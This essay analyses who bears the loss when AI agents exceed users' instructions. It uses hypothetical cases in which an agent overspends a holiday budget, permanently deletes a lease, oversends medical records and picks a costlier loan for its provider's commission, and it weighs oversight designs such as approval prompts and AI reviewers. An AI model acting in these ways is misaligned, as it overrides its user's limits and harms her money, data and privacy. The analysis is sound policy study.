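PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that an enforcement attorney from New York, speaking at a banking conference in November 2026, said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks could find themselves "underwriting the risk" of agents' mistakes, because Regulation E makes them correct certain errors.

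Federal officials have mostly not proposed new rules. Chargeflow reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, but warned companies not to use agents to escape blame. State attorneys general want Congress to do more, whereas federal banking agencies have left AI agents out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

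Existing law may already make some providers pay. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarizes an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which expects claims for defective design and negligence. The firm adds that contracts between companies don't bind consumers, and courts may look critically at disclaimers by a company that designed or controlled the agent. Since January 2026, a California law has prevented companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI itself caused the harm. But a user would still have to prove her case, and few people would go to court over $1,200.

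The main argument for making providers pay automatically is that they can prevent the loss most cheaply. A provider can have ordinary code add up the payments and refuse any that would take the total over $3,000. The user can't build this check, and the hotel can't see the limit. If the provider had to refund the excess, it would have a reason to write the code.

Refunds might cost providers little when software can check the limit. If one booking in a thousand went over its limit by $1,200, refunds would average $1.20 per booking. The real rate is unknown, but if refunds are too expensive for a provider, its agent breaks limits too often.

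Automatic liability works less well for vague instructions. If a user asked for a "reasonable" hotel and later disliked the price, the provider would have to pay for her changing her mind or argue about what she meant. Some users would also falsely claim afterwards that they had set limits. The provider would need to keep a record of the instruction that the user could also check, since otherwise the provider would hold the only evidence in a dispute about its own mistake.

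A rule could therefore cover explicit limits on price, dates or recipients and leave vaguer complaints to ordinary contract law. It would also have to deal with a user who enjoys the expensive hotel and then asks for $1,200 back. It could require her to reject the booking promptly, as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act requires of a shopper after an error on a seller's website. The provider would then have to cover whatever the hotel refused to refund.

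### Is this paternalism?

A competent adult might object to all these limits. Suppose a frequent traveller has used the same agent for two years, keeps only $3,000 in the account it can reach, and would accept the risk of an error in return for a lower fee. A rule that makes the provider liable whatever the contract says denies him that bargain and makes him help pay for other people's losses. Maryland's law stops a person from letting a company sell her health data in return for a discount, even if she understands exactly what will happen to the data.

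John Stuart Mill is the usual authority for this objection. In *On Liberty* (1859), he held that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others: "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Joel Feinberg developed the idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). He rejected what he called hard paternalism, which overrides a person's voluntary choice for her own good. But he accepted soft paternalism, which interferes only when a choice is not voluntary enough to be really hers, or temporarily, while finding out whether it is.

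Many of the limits can be justified without paternalism because they protect people other than the user. A ban on delegating votes protects other voters. Data rules partly protect people like the pregnant customers who told the shop nothing but whose purchases revealed their pregnancies. Mill doesn't object to such limits in principle, but someone still has to show that the harm to others is real.

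Some limits also preserve a person's ability to choose. Mill denied that anyone could validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. Using an AI agent is nothing like slavery, but a rule that users can always change an agent's settings or dismiss it has a similar purpose. If users could waive that right, every provider might put the waiver in its standard terms, and users would lose the right without deciding to give it up.

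Refusing to enforce a contract is also different from forbidding someone to make it. In a 2000 article on unconscionable contracts, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that a court can decline to help one party exploit another without claiming to know what is good for the weaker party. The user remains free to pay an unfair cancellation fee, but the hotel can't get a court to make her pay it.

The most direct reply for payments is that users cannot estimate what the risk will cost them. Suppose a provider offers the frequent traveller a plan without refunds for $1 a month less. To judge the offer, he needs to know how often the agent exceeds its limits, by how much and whether the next update will make it worse. The provider can learn this from millions of transactions, while he has seen perhaps thirty. Feinberg held that a choice based on a serious mistake about the risks is not fully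 voluntary, and that a choice must be more voluntary when the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse.

This reply doesn't apply to the traveller's separate account, which caps his loss at $3,000 however badly the agent behaves. He may know that he can afford to lose that much. The reply would also be weaker if providers published how often their agents overspend and by how much. A customer with those figures could reasonably choose the cheaper plan, and the law would need a better reason to stop him than his ignorance of the risk.

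## How do consent, duties, defaults and limits compare on the same cases?

A refund rule that the frequent traveller cannot waive might cost him a dollar a month. Much more is at stake when an agent handles someone's email or borrows money in her name.

Suppose the holiday user gives her agent four other jobs. It repeats her $90 grocery order every Friday, but one week it buys twelve cartons of milk instead of two. She tells it to clean up her inbox, and it permanently deletes thousands of old messages, including her only copy of her lease. She asks for an appointment with a heart specialist, and it sends her whole medical record to a clinic that has no appointments left, then to a second clinic. She asks it to borrow $5,000 for a new roof, and it takes out a three-year loan at 14% because the lender pays the agent's provider a commission. Another lender would have charged 9%. In the original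 holiday case, it spends $4,200 instead of $3,000.

The first table shows what the agent could do if only one of the four approaches applied. The limit on health records resembles Maryland's privacy law, and the other limits are rules that a legislature could adopt.

| Request | Consent | Duties | Defaults | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the groceries | Buy what she agreed to | Buy it, without switching brands for a fee | Buy it, but ask if the total is unusual | No special limit |
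| Book the $3,000 holiday | Buy anything suitable within the budget | Choose only for her benefit | Ask before buying anything non-refundable | Make no payment that breaks the budget |
| Clean up the inbox | Delete, if "clean up" covers it | Delete only what a careful assistant would | Archive, and ask before deleting | Never delete permanently |
| Book a specialist | Send any records she agreed to share | Send what helps her get the right appointment | Send the referral letter, and ask before sending more | Send only what the booking requires |
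| Borrow $5,000 | Sign any loan she let it choose | Find the best loan for her | Compare loans, then ask | Leave the signature to her |

The second table shows what happens after the mistake, and what the strictest rule would cost a user who knows what she is doing.

| Request | Who notices | Who pays if only consent counts | Who else could pay | What a competent user loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
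| Groceries | The user, on Friday | The user, unless the shop takes the milk back | The provider, if she had fixed the quantity | A few seconds a week, if she must confirm every order |
| Holiday | The user, on her card statement | The user, who is $1,200 over budget | The provider, if it must refund overspending | A slightly cheaper agent |
| Inbox | Perhaps nobody, until she needs the lease | The user, and money won't bring the lease back | The provider, if its agent was careless | The chance to have an agent erase mail for good |
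| Specialist | Probably nobody | The user, in lost privacy | The provider, through a fine or damages | The freedom to send a fuller record |
| Loan | Probably nobody, since she never sees the 9% offer | The user, who pays about $430 extra | The provider, for disloyalty | A few minutes to read and sign |

### Where the answers differ

The choice of approach hardly matters in the grocery case. The user will notice the milk, the mistake costs perhaps $40, and a default of asking the user about unusual totals would probably have caught it.

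In the inbox case, it is unclear what the user consented to. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, points out that "clean up my Gmail" could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compares two ways of following a similar instruction about a downloads folder. Moving a file to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is reasonable, but deleting it permanently is harder to justify. Archiving by default is safer still, because the user might not look for her lease for a year.

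Asking the user about each deletion would protect her less. The experiment in Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* included a request to permanently delete an old work timesheet, which was not part of the task. Twelve of the 34 people who had to approve every action allowed it, as did 17 of the 29 whose own rules told the assistant to ask. Some may have been happy to lose the timesheet. A ban on permanent deletion would be too strict, because a consultant who has promised to erase a client's files could no longer give the job to an agent.

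The medical records are the hardest case. A refund can't undo the disclosure to the first clinic, and a duty that courts enforce afterwards offers little protection if nobody notices the breach. This favours a rule that applies before the agent sends anything. But a patient with a rare condition may want the specialist to see everything, and she may be a better judge of what is relevant than the people who write the rule. A default would let her send everything, but a strict limit would allow that only if the clinic needed the full record.

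For decisions this sensitive, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* suggests requiring authentication instead of a yes or no, so she might have to enter a password before the agent could send the file. This would stop other people from approving the transfer, and the extra effort might make her pause, but it wouldn't show that she had looked at the file's contents.

In the loan case, the most important protection is a duty of loyalty. Requiring the borrower's signature would ensure that she saw the 14% rate, but she might not learn of the 9% offer that the agent passed over. The signature is still worth requiring, because borrowing $5,000 is the kind of rare and serious decision for which Richards and Hartzog thought consent works best, and signing would take a competent borrower only a few minutes.

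In the holiday case, a hard spending cap still leaves the user in control of her budget, because the agent can ask her to raise it if the perfect hotel would bring the total to $3,050. But she can't give up her refund if the agent goes over the cap without asking, and the frequent traveller objects to that restriction.

### When is a question worth asking?

Many of these answers involve asking the user, which helps only if she notices what is wrong. The simpler rule for defaults, to ask when *pL* > *c*, assumed that she would. Now let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful and *q* the chance that she catches the harm when asked, with *L* still the loss and *c* the cost of asking. Asking pays when

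*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose one action in 200 is harmful and would cost her $1,000, so *p* is 0.005 and the expected loss is $5 per action. If she catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, asking her saves $0.68 per action. If she catches 59.6%, as Yan's participants did when they had to approve everything, it saves $2.98.

These two values of *q* come from very different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much a better prompt would help. The testers had to catch one dangerous command, while more than a third of the errands that Yan's participants judged went beyond the task, and some of those were fairly harmless.

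Yan's study also gives a rough value for *c*, since people who approved every action took about eight seconds per decision. If their time is worth $30 an hour, each decision cost them between six and seven cents. Asking is easily worthwhile at either value of *q* when one action in 200 is harmful. But if only one in 2,000 is, each question saves a user as inattentive as the testers about seven cents, which barely covers the cost of asking.

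For the groceries, the answer depends on her attention. If one order in 200 contains a $40 mistake, the expected loss is 20 cents per order. Asking saves her about three cents at the lower *q* and 12 cents at the higher one. For the loan, suppose the agent has a one-in-ten chance of picking a lender who costs her $430 more. Even at the lower *q*, asking would save her $5.85 on average, equivalent to almost 12 minutes of her time. This assumes the prompt shows her the 9% offer. If it doesn't, *q* is close to zero, and asking does almost nothing to prevent the loss.

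The same arithmetic can show when a longer prompt is worth reading. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the fullest prompt raised *q* from 45% to 75.8% but took people 17 seconds longer. At $30 an hour, that time costs 14 cents, so the longer prompt is worthwhile when the expected loss is above about 46 cents. The real threshold is probably higher, because ordinary users are less alert than those volunteers were.

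An unnecessary question takes time to answer, and if repeated prompts were what made Anthropic's testers less watchful, it also makes later questions less useful. If one action in 2,000 is harmful, the testers' drop in *q* from 17% to 5% would cut the value of asking from 8.5 cents to 2.5 cents, the equivalent of three seconds of her time.

Users also sometimes refuse harmless actions. Yan's participants who were asked to approve every action refused about 6% of the actions their tasks required. If each mistaken refusal costs $2 to fix, that adds about 12 cents to every question, which is more than the cost of answering it.

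When several agents work for one person, answering one agent's question delays the answers to the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search old records for a missing preference, ask the user, or work on other parts of the task. They prove that, because of this delay, no rule that ranks each agent's question separately is always best. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, since the user can answer while it continues.

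Searching saves her attention, but repeated searches soon stop being worthwhile. Suppose there is an even chance that her old emails show whether she accepts non-refundable fares, and that a search finds the answer 60% of the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the chance drops to 17%, and after two, to 8%.

In 864 simulated cases, the average cost was 18% to 31% lower with the researchers' method for coordinating questions than with three common rules for when to ask. But their model assumes the person always answers correctly, so it doesn't account for fatigue.

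*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of the formula. The agent estimates how likely each of the user's possible preferences is and how good its best choice would be without asking. It then estimates how much better its choice would be, on average, if it heard her answer first, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking her. In tests that included choosing flights and shopping online, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. It suits questions such as "morning or evening?", where almost any answer is informative. It is less suited to permission requests, because a click on "allow" is informative only if she has read the request.

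Some losses are hard to put a dollar value on, such as a stranger learning about the user's heart condition. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a fuller rule that subtracts separate penalties for interruptions, questions, mistakes and lost privacy from the benefit of the task. It also counts long-term benefits that the user endorses, and warns against treating her acceptance as a score to maximize. Someone still has to decide how much convenience justifies a given loss of privacy, and the user and the provider may disagree.

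The formula also leaves out the value of deciding for oneself. Suppose the agent is certain to choose the hotel the user would have chosen. Then *p* is zero and the formula gives no reason to ask her, but she may have been looking forward to choosing. Someone else might pay to avoid the choice. A provider can't determine these preferences by estimating losses more accurately, so it has to let users say which decisions they want to make themselves.

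### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

Nobody can calculate *p*, *q* and *L* for every action, so most proposals sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether the user could undo them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple version: deleting files, sending emails and making purchases always require approval because they are irreversible. Under this rule, the user would have to confirm her groceries every Friday and approve each email to a hotel. The rule relies heavily on her consent, and she probably couldn't consider so many requests carefully.

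*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), asks less of her. It proposes giving agents standing permissions for low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. These permissions could be based on an agent's safety certificate or reputation score instead of the user's answer. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would get access only while it needed it, sometimes after approval by a person or a third party. An agent booking the specialist might therefore have access to the medical record for only a few minutes.

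Their proposal still requires the user's consent for irreversible or high-consequence actions and lets her withdraw it at any time, though possibly with an exit penalty. A large penalty would make the right to withdraw much less valuable. They would rely on insurance for the remaining harm. Insurance could help with the $1,200 but not with the lease.

Another design applies fixed rules before asking the user anything. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks whatever a "deny" rule forbids, then lets through whatever an "allow" rule covers, and sends the rest to a person. Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code adds an AI reviewer, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. An organization can also prohibit actions even when its own users ask for them. Users have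 fewer questions to answer under these designs, but those questions are often the hardest ones.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes defining high-stakes actions in a written policy rather than leaving that decision to the model. Before making a binding commitment, the agent would prepare everything, state exactly what it was about to do and what would change, and wait for approval.

Pochampally's results support giving agents explicit rules about when to ask. Models chose to ask much more often when judging a proposed action than when carrying out the task themselves. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate was 47.5% when judging and 4.2% when acting. But three models that were given an explicit rule followed it at least 97% of the time, though those tests were fairly easy and real instructions often conflict.

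People also disagree about when an agent should go ahead. Three computer science students labelled the same 156 scenarios for Pochampally, and all three chose the same response in only 79. The students were also more willing than the models to allow actions the user hadn't requested. When the instruction no longer included the action, the share of students' votes for going ahead fell from 81% to 53%, while the models' rate of going ahead fell by at least 78 percentage points. Three students can't represent all users, but if people this similar disagree so often, an agent that follows a single rule for everyone will ask some users too often and others too rarely.

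The permissions also need to change over time. Users who click "always allow" gradually widen what an agent may do, and Wang, Li and Tian found that only two of 21 working systems had any way to narrow it again. They also suggest looking for ambiguities before the task starts, when the user is already thinking about the task. For example, a user can more easily answer "Should I archive or delete?" before the agent opens the inbox than after it has sorted half the messages.

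IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government for organizations that use agents, starts by limiting which tools and systems an agent can reach. It then requires human approval at important points, such as payments above a set amount. Unusually, it calls for checks on whether the approval still works, for example by tracking how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. This amounts to monitoring *q*, though an organization would learn more by planting a few requests that people ought to refuse, as Anthropic did.

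All these designs leave some decisions to a person who may click "yes" without thinking. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which the agent can carry out only the exact act a person has approved. The system records each approval under that person's name, even if they approved the act without considering it, much as the law holds people to documents they sign without reading.

This would let a provider shift losses to users by asking for their approval. If users catch 13.6% of harmful actions, the other 86.4% go ahead with their approval. A refund rule could prevent this by making the provider pay for overspending unless it had stated plainly in the prompt that the purchase would exceed the user's limit. "This hotel brings your total to $4,200, which is $1,200 over your limit" would meet that requirement, but "Approve hotel, $2,500?" would not.
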